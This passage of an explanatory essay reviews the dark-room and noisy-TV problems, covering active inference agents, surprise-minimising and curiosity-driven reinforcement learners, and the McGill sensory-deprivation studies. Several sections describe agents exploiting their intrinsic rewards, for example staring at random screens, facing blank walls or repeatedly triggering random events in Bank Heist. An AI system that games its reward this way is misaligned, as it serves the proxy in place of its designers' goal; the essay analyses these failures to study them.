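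The dispute has continued with *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), which examines four formulas for expected free energy that other papers often treat as equivalent. In one mathematical setting, the paper finds a justification for the basic definition, but that justification covers only two of the four formulas. In another setting, only a limited class of preferences is compatible with the rest of the agent's model.

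Nuijten and colleagues keep ordinary free energy as the objective but add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make the agent expect informative observations. For example, an observation from which the agent would learn ln 2 nats about a lasting feature of the world gets twice the weight of one from which it would learn nothing. Minimising ordinary free energy then gives the expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that learn more parts of their model.

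This lets a single objective cover both perception and planning. But Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors so that the derivation yields expected free energy, which leaves open why an animal would have those priors. Evolution may well have supplied them, since curious animals find food, but the derivation gives no evidence for this biological hypothesis.

### When there is nothing left to learn

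*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that if an agent has no preferences, its expected free energy reduces to information gain. Such an agent keeps exploring only while it has something to learn. A second look at the sign gives it no new information. Even when there is always more to learn, the gains soon become tiny. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at first, one toss yields about 0.19 nats of information about the bias, but the hundredth yields only about 0.005. An agent that preferred the dark by 0.05 nats per step would choose it over the coin within ten tosses.

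Once an agent has learned its surroundings, it has no uncertainty left to reduce, so only its preferences can motivate it. An agent that prefers darkness will go back to the dark room, and one with no preferences has no reason to go anywhere. Real surroundings keep changing, so an animal always has more to learn, but learning doesn't explain why people leave a familiar bedroom to have breakfast in a familiar kitchen.

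Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, suggest that agents could learn their preferences from experience. When they removed the reward from FrozenLake, a simple grid game, their agent still explored to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not, but another agent that tracked its uncertainty behaved much like theirs. When their agent could also learn preferences, it settled into a niche of outcomes it had found it could achieve. They note that this niche might look "reward minimising" to a reinforcement-learning researcher. If darkness is the easiest outcome to achieve, the agent could well learn to prefer the dark room.

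### Known noise and new hidden states

Expected free energy is supposed to protect an agent from noise, which holds the attention of some reward-driven agents indefinitely. Whether it does depends on how the agent models the noise. *Scaling active inference* (2019) writes the information gain about hidden states as a difference between two entropies:

information gain = uncertainty about the next observation − the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state.

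If a television shows one of eight pictures at random at each step, the agent's uncertainty about the next picture is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats.

- **Known noise.** The agent's model has one hidden state, "the television is on", which produces all eight pictures with equal probability. Knowing this state leaves the full 2.08 nats of uncertainty, so the information gain is 2.08 − 2.08 = 0.
- **A new hidden state each time.** The model treats each picture as the sign of a different hidden state, which changes at random at every step. Knowing the state would leave no uncertainty, so the gain is 2.08 − 0 = 2.08 nats at every step for ever.

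Watching longer can't correct the agent, because both models give each picture a probability of 1/8 and so predict the television equally well. The agent that models the pictures as new states gets three times as much information from each picture as it got from the sign, which was useful only once. It will leave only for something it prefers to any single picture by more than 8 to 1.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that active inference favours observations that are both informative and predictable. This should steer an agent away from noise, but only if its model treats the noise as noise. The alternative objective of Millidge and colleagues is worse in this respect because it also favours states that produce unpredictable observations. If the agent had equal preferences for the eight pictures and darkness, this objective would score noise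 2.08 nats better than darkness, even if the agent's model treated the noise as noise.

A designer could count only information about things that last, such as which door hides the food. This would fix the television example, since the agent learns nothing lasting from random pictures. But the formula doesn't define what counts as lasting, so the agent or its designer must still decide.

### An agent that needed the opposite sign

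*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, by Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), describes an active inference agent whose memory is a graph that people can read. Each belief state predicts exactly one observation, so the agent can represent random observations only as random moves between states. Pazem and colleagues warn that an agent driven only by the uncertainty of those moves could fall into a "curiosity trap", always choosing actions with random outcomes.

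They also ran into the dark-room problem in their equations. They wanted the agent to explore before they gave it a goal, so for this phase they needed preferences that would encourage it to improve its model. They tried setting the preferences equal to the agent's own predictions, averaged over the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action a in state b then becomes

G(a) = D(p(next state | b, a) ‖ p(next state | b)),

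which measures how far the results of that action differ from what the agent expects on average. Minimising G means choosing the least distinctive action, and Pazem and colleagues recognised this as dark-room behaviour.

For example, suppose an agent in a dark room can sit, lie down or leave, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. Two of the three actions keep it in the room, so staying has a G of ln(3/2) = 0.41 and leaving has a G of ln 3 = 1.10. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ζG), where ζ is normally negative. With ζ = −1, the probability of leaving drops from 1/3 to 1/5. If the agent keeps updating its average expectations and repeating the calculation, the probability falls to 1/9, then 1/17, and approaches zero.

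Pazem and colleagues solve this by making ζ positive while the agent explores. With ζ = +1, the probability of leaving at the first step rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the agent favour *high* expected free energy, the reverse of the usual rule. Standard active inference agents avoid the problem because their preferences are not simply copies of their predictions.

### Are these preferences desires?

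Junker and colleagues argue that these preferences are desires, based on how standard active inference agents store information. These agents use several tables of numbers, labelled with letters. Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state, and table B holds how its actions change the state. A separate table, C, holds its preferences.

Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It correctly learns to expect blue and updates table A, but table C still encodes a preference for red. The agent uses C to choose between plans, and evidence about the world doesn't change C. When the world doesn't match C, the agent tries to change the world. A philosophical tradition going back to David Hume distinguishes desires from beliefs by these features.

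Defenders often reply that preferred outcomes *are* prior beliefs, as *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) puts it. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, so calling a preference a belief doesn't show what role the distribution plays. Da Costa and colleagues themselves note that they do not use "belief" in the everyday sense.

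Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that one could read a reward function as a set of preferences, or the reverse, but they think agents use the two differently. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state. An active inference agent tries to divide its time among states in proportion to its preferences, so one that prefers coffee to tea by 3 to 1 might have tea one morning in four. This difference in behaviour may be real, but it doesn't make the preference for coffee a belief.

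A more ambitious reply is to have the agent learn its preferences by the same rule as its beliefs, as in later work by Sajid and others that Junker and colleagues discuss. They imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. An agent that learns its preferences this way can hardly come to like one thing while expecting another, and it could no longer hate a dark room it had got used to.

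Some proponents of the free-energy principle, including Friston in places, draw the more radical conclusion that goals and desires do not really exist, and that there are only systems that appear to predict their surroundings. Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on how we read the principle. If it means only that we can describe any lasting system *as if* it minimised free energy, it places no limits on the system's internal mechanism, which could include desires.

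## What do artificial agents built to minimise surprise do?

Engineers can test the dark-room objection by building an agent whose only goal is to minimise surprise. Glen Berseth and colleagues built one called SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), which later researchers use for comparison. It learns to play Tetris without any reward from the game, but it stands still in a quiet maze.

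### How SMiRL computes its reward

SMiRL rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble the ones it has already visited. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that works like this:

1. At the start of each episode (one run of the game), the record of past states is empty.
2. After every action, the program adds the new state to the record and fits a probability distribution to the whole record. In Tetris, a state is a grid of filled and empty cells. The program works out how often each cell has been filled so far and treats the cells as independent.
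3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the next state. In other words, it is minus the surprisal.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learns which actions bring the highest total reward over the episode.

If a cell has been empty in nine frames out of ten, finding it empty again lowers the reward by 0.11, and finding it filled lowers the reward by 2.30. Like the agent that kept revising its expectation of light, SMiRL comes to favour whatever it has seen most.

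The agent also receives the fitted distribution as an input, because the reward for a given state can change during an episode. This lets the agent accept some surprise early to reach a situation it can then keep stable.

### Skill in Tetris, idleness in a maze

In Tetris, blocks keep arriving and filling empty cells even if the agent does nothing, so it has to clear rows to keep the board familiar. Hugessen and colleagues found that their surprise-minimising agent consistently survived the full 200 steps of an episode. Surprise was also a better training signal than the game's own reward, perhaps because that reward was only a penalty of 100 for losing.

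The same study included two simple worlds built to show the contrast. In Butterflies, the agent moves around a grid where butterflies fly at random. An agent rewarded for minimising surprise learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer causes surprises. In Maze, nothing moves except the agent, and the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still. An agent rewarded for maximising surprise found the exit of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

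The same reward can produce both results. Suppose a lamp flickers at random, on half the time, until someone presses a switch that keeps it off. Over 100 steps, an agent that ignores the switch will experience an average total of at least 69 nats of surprise (100 × ln 2). If it presses the switch at once, and starts with a count of one each for "on" and "off", the total is only 4.6 nats (ln 101). If the lamp is broken and always off, the total is 4.6 nats even if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to learn what the switch does.

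In experiments by Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, SMiRL agents learned to press a switch that stopped flashing lights. But an agent could reduce its surprise by just as much if it turned to face a blank wall. In a world of four rooms, where the agents saw only a small window around themselves, they stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

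The results in the shooting game Doom are similarly mixed. SMiRL agents can learn to play it without any task reward. But in a scenario where the agent moves sideways to avoid enemy fire, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL had not reached the right-hand edge of the map after 1,000 training steps. It also earned less game reward than their proposed method.

Surprise minimisation has had some practical success in systems that other factors already keep active. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes robots whose controllers evolved to make their observations predictable. Simple group behaviours emerged in simulation and on real robots, and they varied with how crowded the swarm was. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL's reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the ordinary reward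 of an agent that managed energy use. This made energy use steadier than the ordinary reward alone did. In that system the task reward supplies the goal, and the surprise term only has to discourage erratic behaviour.

### Setting a surprise-seeker against a surprise-avoider

Fickinger and colleagues prove that an agent that only minimises surprise gets stuck in a dark room, and that one that only maximises it can get stuck at a noisy TV. They assume that each observation reveals which state the agent is in. The entropy of its observations then splits into two parts:

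entropy of observations = average noise within the states visited + entropy of the states visited.

A minimiser can bring the second part to zero by staying in one state, and it can make the first part as small as possible by choosing the state whose observations have the least entropy. Fickinger and colleagues call such a state a dark room.

A maximiser tries to make every possible observation equally common. If three rooms each have a single unchanging view and a fourth has a television that shows eight pictures at random, there are 11 possible observations, so the agent spends 8/11 of its time (73%) at the television. With 1,000 pictures, it spends 99.7%.

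The Adversarial Surprise method has two policies that take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy acts first and receives the negative of whatever Control then earns, so it is rewarded for leaving Control somewhere surprising. Explore gains little by leaving Control in front of a noisy television if Control can walk away before its turn ends. Explore earns more by varying where Control ends up.

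Fickinger and colleagues prove that this game brings the agent within one turn's travel of every state. The proof assumes that Control can reach a dark room from anywhere in one turn, so it applies only to worlds with many dark rooms.

In one experiment, the two policies learn to respond to each other. The agent starts in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Early in training, the agent moves at random. Control then learns to go to the dark room, and Explore learns to return to the noisy room and get as far from the door as possible. Finally, Control learns to use its first turn to lock the agent in the dark room.

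So the most complex skill in this experiment was a way of staying in the dark room. Control needed it only because Explore kept causing disturbances, as falling blocks do in Tetris. Adversarial Surprise can therefore produce skilled behaviour in a quiet world by adding a source of disturbance, but it gives Control no incentive to leave the dark room.

The method also earned more game reward than SMiRL and three other methods in three of four Atari games, although none of the methods was trained on that reward. However, Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times and plotted the best three runs, so the graphs don't show how the methods typically perform.

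### Choosing between the two

Hugessen and colleagues say adversarial training can be unstable. They also describe Mixture of Surprises, a simpler method that gives one agent two sets of skills, one for seeking surprise and one for avoiding it. Both methods switch between the two objectives on a fixed schedule, whatever the environment is like. Their own method instead lets the agent learn which objective to use.

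Before each episode, their program chooses between minimising and maximising surprise. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner tries several options and gradually favours the one that pays best. The payoff is

|entropy of the agent's states − entropy of a random agent's states| / entropy of a random agent's states.

For example, if a random agent's entropy is 100, a minimiser with an entropy of 95 scores 0.05 and a maximiser with an entropy of 140 scores 0.40, so the program would mostly maximise. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from a random agent's must be controlling its surroundings.

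The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in Maze and minimise it in Tetris, and did well at both. In a large Butterflies grid, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small grid, where even a random agent caught most of them, it learned to maximise surprise, which led it to avoid them. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies in the large grid, the agent's choice changed with butterfly density. The agent's choice is rewarded according to how much it can change its entropy, so it may favour the easier change over the useful one.

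In simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent did about as well in *Freeway* and *Breakout* as an agent trained on the score. In *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so raising or lowering entropy gave little guidance on how to play.

### One reward instead of two

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching between objectives changes the agent's reward even when the environment stays the same, which makes learning harder. Their agent, PRIME, has a single reward based on

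information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty.

With λ = 0.5, the television with eight pictures scores 0 − 0.5 × 2.08 = −1.04 once the agent knows the pictures are random. A familiar dark room scores 0, and an unfamiliar, noise-free place with something to learn scores above 0. The agent should therefore explore first and avoid noise later.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on small versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 training runs per method. They compared it with SMiRL and two curiosity methods, random network distillation (RND) and Disagreement. RND rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network. Disagreement rewards an agent for finding places where several learned models make different predictions.

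| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL almost never found the exit, as expected, and was only slightly better than random at catching butterflies. PRIME did reasonably well at both tasks, but so did RND, an older method that did better than PRIME in Maze. These tasks are therefore weak evidence that the new reward is needed. Furutanpey and Dustdar have not yet compared PRIME with the switching methods.

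PRIME's success rate in Maze also fell to 0.04 by the end of training. By then it had learned the maze, which contains no noise to avoid, so every action earned about the same reward. The other intrinsic methods' success rates collapsed too, but the agent trained on the task reward still reached the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Unlike SMiRL, which earns more by staying where it is, PRIME is inactive because it has no incentive to go to the exit.

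### Bad bootstraps

In his reply to the dark-room problem, Friston says that animals have fixed preferences, which the agents above lack. But a fixed preference isn't always enough if the agent also has to learn what its actions do. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) demonstrated this in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* with a simulated bacterium that always expects to be facing a food source.

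At each step, the bacterium senses whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can then run forwards or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. The best strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down. The bacterium starts with random beliefs about what the two actions do and updates them from experience.

Tschantz and colleagues compared simulated bacteria that chose actions only to meet their preference, only to gain information, to do both (by minimising expected free energy), or at random. After 4,000 steps of learning, they tested whether each bacterium could get at least 50 units closer to the food. 36% of the bacteria that had acted only to meet their preference made no progress, while all the others made some. Extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference.

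One of the failed bacteria tumbled all the time. Its model predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing the food, even when it was already facing the right way. Because it never ran, it never got the data that would have corrected this prediction. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor model leads to poor choices, which produce only data that keep the model poor.

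The goal-directed bacteria had the least accurate models overall but the lowest error when predicting the results of their own actions, so prediction error gave little sign that their models were inaccurate. An agent can learn to predict a narrow routine very well and still be wrong about everything outside it.

Adding information gain solved the problem in this simple world. Tschantz and colleagues took a bacterium with the same false belief and gave it a reason to seek information as well as food. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn about tumbling that running became the better choice. It then discovered that running up the gradient kept it facing the food, and carried on running. Bacteria that sought both had less accurate models than those that sought only information, but they learned to reach the food sooner because they spent less time learning things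 they didn't need.

### Is the problem in the objective or the environment?

By Fickinger and colleagues' definition, every environment with a finite number of states has at least one dark room, because some state must be the quietest. An agent that only minimises surprise will try to stay in such a state in any environment because of its objective, but the environment determines how much skill that takes. A maze requires none, while Tetris requires the agent to keep clearing rows.

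How designers implement the objective also matters. In the Atari game *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL did well because avoiding surprise meant avoiding cars. Hugessen and colleagues' minimiser scored zero in the same game. The two groups used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently, which may explain the gap. An agent can avoid being hit by crossing carefully or by never stepping into the road, and either behaviour is consistent with minimising surprise.

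The experiments therefore support a narrower version of the dark-room objection. Minimising surprise can produce complex and useful behaviour, but only if the surroundings keep disturbing the agent and it has no easier way to escape the disturbance. Animals live in surroundings like that, so minimising surprise may explain some of their efforts to keep order, but it doesn't explain why a safe, fed and undisturbed animal would explore.

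## Why does an agent rewarded for surprise get stuck at a noisy TV?

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors has a reason to leave the dark room, where it never makes any. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes such an agent. A controller chooses actions, and a separate "world model" predicts what the agent will sense next. The controller receives a reward whenever a prediction is wrong, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. But the model learns from these situations, so its errors fall and the reward runs out. The controller then gets "bored", as Schmidhuber puts it, and turns to parts of the world that the model still can't predict.

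Schmidhuber also saw the flaw in this idea, which he had published shortly before. If part of the world is random, the model will keep making errors there, so the controller will keep collecting rewards even though the model isn't improving. He proposed rewarding the improvement instead of the error, a solution that a later section examines. His paper *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) compares the two failures. An agent that always stays in the dark and an agent in front of a screen of white noise both have uninteresting histories, the first because nothing changes and the second because nothing forms a pattern.

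### Curiosity as prediction error

Prediction error became a popular reward again after Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made it work with images. They thought that predicting every pixel was the wrong goal. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze would never predict where each leaf will be, so it would stay curious about them for ever, even though the leaves make no difference to it. Their agent therefore predicts a summary of the image:

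1. A neural network turns the current image into 288 numbers, called features. After the agent acts, the network does the same with the next image.
2. An inverse model receives both sets of features and guesses which action the agent took. The network learns features that make this guess easier, so it has no incentive to keep anything unrelated to the agent's actions.
3. A forward model receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
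4. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a constant. If there were only two features, with predicted values of 0.2 and 0.5 and actual values of 0.6 and 0.2, the squared difference would be 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns which actions bring the most reward, while both models continue to learn from what the agent sees.

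Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room map from the game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. Starting about 350 steps away, an agent without curiosity never found it, and neither did one rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels. The full method found it in two runs, though each method was run only three times. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge enemies, perhaps because dying sent it back to places it could already predict.

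### The three rooms again

In the three-room example, an agent rewarded for squared error gets an average reward of 1 per visit to the TV. The puzzle room also gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, but the reward falls by a tenth with each later visit. Once the agent has tried the puzzle, it therefore gets the most reward by spending the rest of its time at the TV. A real agent would need several visits to each room to learn this, because the error at the TV varies widely between visits.

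A quieter TV lets the agent learn more of the puzzle before it gets stuck. If the variance of the noise is 0.5, the puzzle gives more reward than the TV for the first seven visits, and the agent then leaves with 48% of the original error remaining. If the variance is 0.1, the agent stays for 22 visits and leaves with just under 10% remaining. The puzzle's error eventually falls below any fixed level of noise, so the agent always ends up at the TV.

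An agent can get stuck even if it knows that the TV is random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent with a perfect model still earns an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will seek out the most random events it can find.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this for an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Play keeps the display on. The agent controls the digits on the display, but their colours change at random. The agent knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from watching.

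An agent rewarded for surprisal always chooses play, however much it discounts the future. The first observation gives 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. After that, the random colour gives 1 bit at every second step for ever in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. An agent that skips the inspection will also find the alarm more surprising on average, so it earns more reward by remaining ignorant.

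### A maze with a television

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using Pathak's features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The noisy-TV problem did not appear in these games, so the researchers built a maze to demonstrate it.

The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained only on this reward never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

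Burda and colleagues tested two kinds of curious agent, one using Pathak's features and one using features from a network with fixed random weights. The television drastically slowed learning for both, though some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The learning curves average only a few runs, so they show that the problem is real but not how often an agent recovers.

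The size of the curiosity reward determines whether watching is the better choice. Suppose the television provides a reward of 0.01 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a goal 100 steps away provides a single reward of 1. Watching forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while going to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so even an agent that knows the way should stay at the television. If the television provides 0.001 per step, watching is worth 0.1 and the agent should go to the goal, but it has to find the goal first.

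*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem in another maze simulator, where the unpredictable results of firing could keep a curious agent shooting. Under the paper's method, a view is novel only if it is many steps away from the views in the agent's memory. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so shooting earns no bonus.

### Why noise the agent can trigger is harder to filter out

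Pathak and colleagues had also tested their agent with noise, by replacing 40% of every image with static. Their agent still got a perfect score, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse. But the agent couldn't get more static by behaving differently, as it could with a television and a remote control.

Letting the agent change the channel also defeats the reasoning behind Pathak's features. The network can ignore a television that changes channel by itself, because the picture gives no clue to the agent's last action. But when the agent changes the channel, a new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the network needs features that distinguish one picture from another. The forward model then has to predict which picture will come next, which is impossible, so pressing the button always earns a reward.

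Hou and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in a three-room 3D maze. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The established exploration methods they tested covered less of the maze with either kind of noise, and the noise that the agent could trigger reduced coverage more.

Triggered noise can also occur in games not designed as tests. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives around a maze robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent using Pathak's features explored at first, but then repeatedly drove in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite.

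### Random network distillation

Two months after the maze study, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving the agent something else to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers for the images the agent has seen. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones.

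Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that can't represent the answer, and training that fails to find the best model. Only error from too little data is useful for exploration. The target network always produces the same output for the same image, and the second network can match it, so the method should avoid errors from randomness and from an inadequate model. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier methods without special help had found about half.

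The method can still fail at a television that keeps showing new images, even though the answer for each image is fixed. If the television has eight pictures, the second network will have seen each about 100 times after 800 views, and the reward will be small. If it has a million pictures, the agent will probably see no repeats in 800 views, and the reward will fall only if the network can generalise from some random pictures to others.

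Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed this problem in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds made of rooms and doors. They changed an action that did nothing so that choosing it filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent using random network distillation explored well without this noise but poorly with it.

### Disagreement among several models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several models to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. In nearly deterministic games, this worked about as well as the best existing methods or slightly better.

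At the TV in the three-room example, each model should learn to predict the average, which is 0. If each model has seen n independent draws, its estimate of the average has a variance of 1/n. After 100 visits, the models' predictions are therefore close together, with an expected disagreement of only 0.01, but their mean squared error is still about 1.

Disagreement and random network distillation are closely related in theory. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, the expected squared error of random network distillation equals the variance among separately trained models. But this result applies when both methods receive the same input, and in exploring agents they usually don't. Disagreement depends on the current observation and action,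 while random network distillation depends on the next observation. When an agent in a familiar room presses the remote, its models have already been trained on that situation and can agree, but the picture that appears is new, so random network distillation can still produce a large error.

This probably explains why disagreement worked despite the noise in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' MiniGrid test, while random network distillation did not. It also suggests that disagreement can fail once a random picture is on the screen, because that picture becomes the input for the next prediction, and the models' predictions may differ after an image they have never seen. Disagreement did fail in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the added action replaced the whole screen with a random photograph. In *Mario*, random pixels affected it even more than photographs did.

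### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed predicting the noise and subtracting it. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance around that prediction, and the reward is

squared error − η × predicted variance,

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. If the network correctly predicts a variance of 1 for the TV room and η is 1, the average reward there is 1 − 1 = 0.

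The network learns the variance by minimising

squared error / variance + λ × ln(variance).

A larger predicted variance reduces the first term but increases the second. For a given average squared error, the sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals that error divided by λ. With λ = 1, the network should predict the right amount of noise. With λ = 10, it should predict a tenth of that amount, leaving nine-tenths of the TV's reward. With λ = 0.1, it should predict ten times the right amount, which would make the reward strongly negative.

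In MiniGrid, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and replaced negative rewards with 0. They counted how many new states an agent found with η = 1:

| λ | New states without the noisy TV | New states with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

In MiniGrid, the method worked very well with the right setting and failed with the others, including the setting that should be correct in theory. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict noise. The choice of setting mattered less in *Mario*. With λ = 1 and η = 2, the agent got as far as 616 units without the noisy TV and 715 with it. Of the methods they tested in *Mario*, only theirs didn't fail badly when they added random pixels. Without a noisy TV, random network distillation and Pathak's features did better than their method.

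An earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), explains the difficulty. The agent observes only its total error, so it has to estimate the variance from that total. If the variance estimate matched the error in the puzzle room, the reward would be 0 there as well, and the agent would have no reason to solve the puzzle. The method therefore relies on the network underestimating the variance in unfamiliar places, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates there may be unreliable.

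*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) rewards the agent with its prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will remain once the model has finished learning. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the model's error just after each update. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, agents using this reward learned a more accurate model than agents using plain prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

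The critic must give more weight to recent errors. On the sixth visit to the puzzle room, the error is 0.59 before the update and 0.53 after it. A critic that used only the latest error after an update would give a reward of 0.59 − 0.53 = 0.06. A critic that averaged the errors after all six updates would estimate 0.70, and the reward would be 0.59 − 0.70 = −0.11. The agent would then prefer the TV, where the average reward is about 0.

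### Recent tests of the filters

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared several exploration rewards in otherwise identical agents. Each agent learned a compact model of its world and used it to plan. In three MiniGrid tasks with noise that the agent could trigger, the methods that did not use several models, including Pathak's features and random network distillation, fell to near-zero success. An established disagreement method kept succeeding, as did the researchers' refinement of it, which reduces the reward for uncertainty that earlier steps in the same plan already cover.

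Hou and colleagues tested all four filters in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car moves back and forth in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and produced a random observation.

| Method | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
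|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak's features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |

Part of each drop in coverage may have nothing to do with curiosity, because an agent that froze the car by accident also lost time. But this can't explain why coverage fell so much more with Pathak's features than with disagreement, since the two had covered almost the same number of cells when there was no noise.

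Subtracting predicted noise did poorly even in the quiet version. In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that this method gave random sequences higher rewards than predictable ones for about 400 training steps before it stopped distinguishing between them. An agent would therefore have spent its early training seeking out noise. Of the four filters, disagreement lost the smallest share of its coverage in MountainCar, but it still lost a third, and it requires training several models.

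## How do people behave in dark rooms and in front of noisy TVs?

In 1951, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to stay in isolated cubicles and do almost nothing, while wearing equipment that restricted sight and touch. *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) reported that the students hallucinated, thought less clearly and could not tolerate the treatment for long.

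According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some students stayed in the cell for six days with short breaks for food, while others quit after one day, giving up the $20 wage. One student hallucinated a gigantic set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. The hallucinations stopped when the students left the cell, but headaches and difficulty studying could continue for 24 hours.

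This is about as close as experimenters have come to putting people in a dark room. If the students had revised their expectations like the agent that got used to darkness, the cubicle should have become less surprising and easier to bear. Some of them quit instead, which fits Friston's view that people have lasting expectations of a varied world, but fits an ordinary desire for stimulation just as well. The cubicle also deprived the students of company and anything to do, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they missed stimulation, company or activity most.

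### Alone with a shock button

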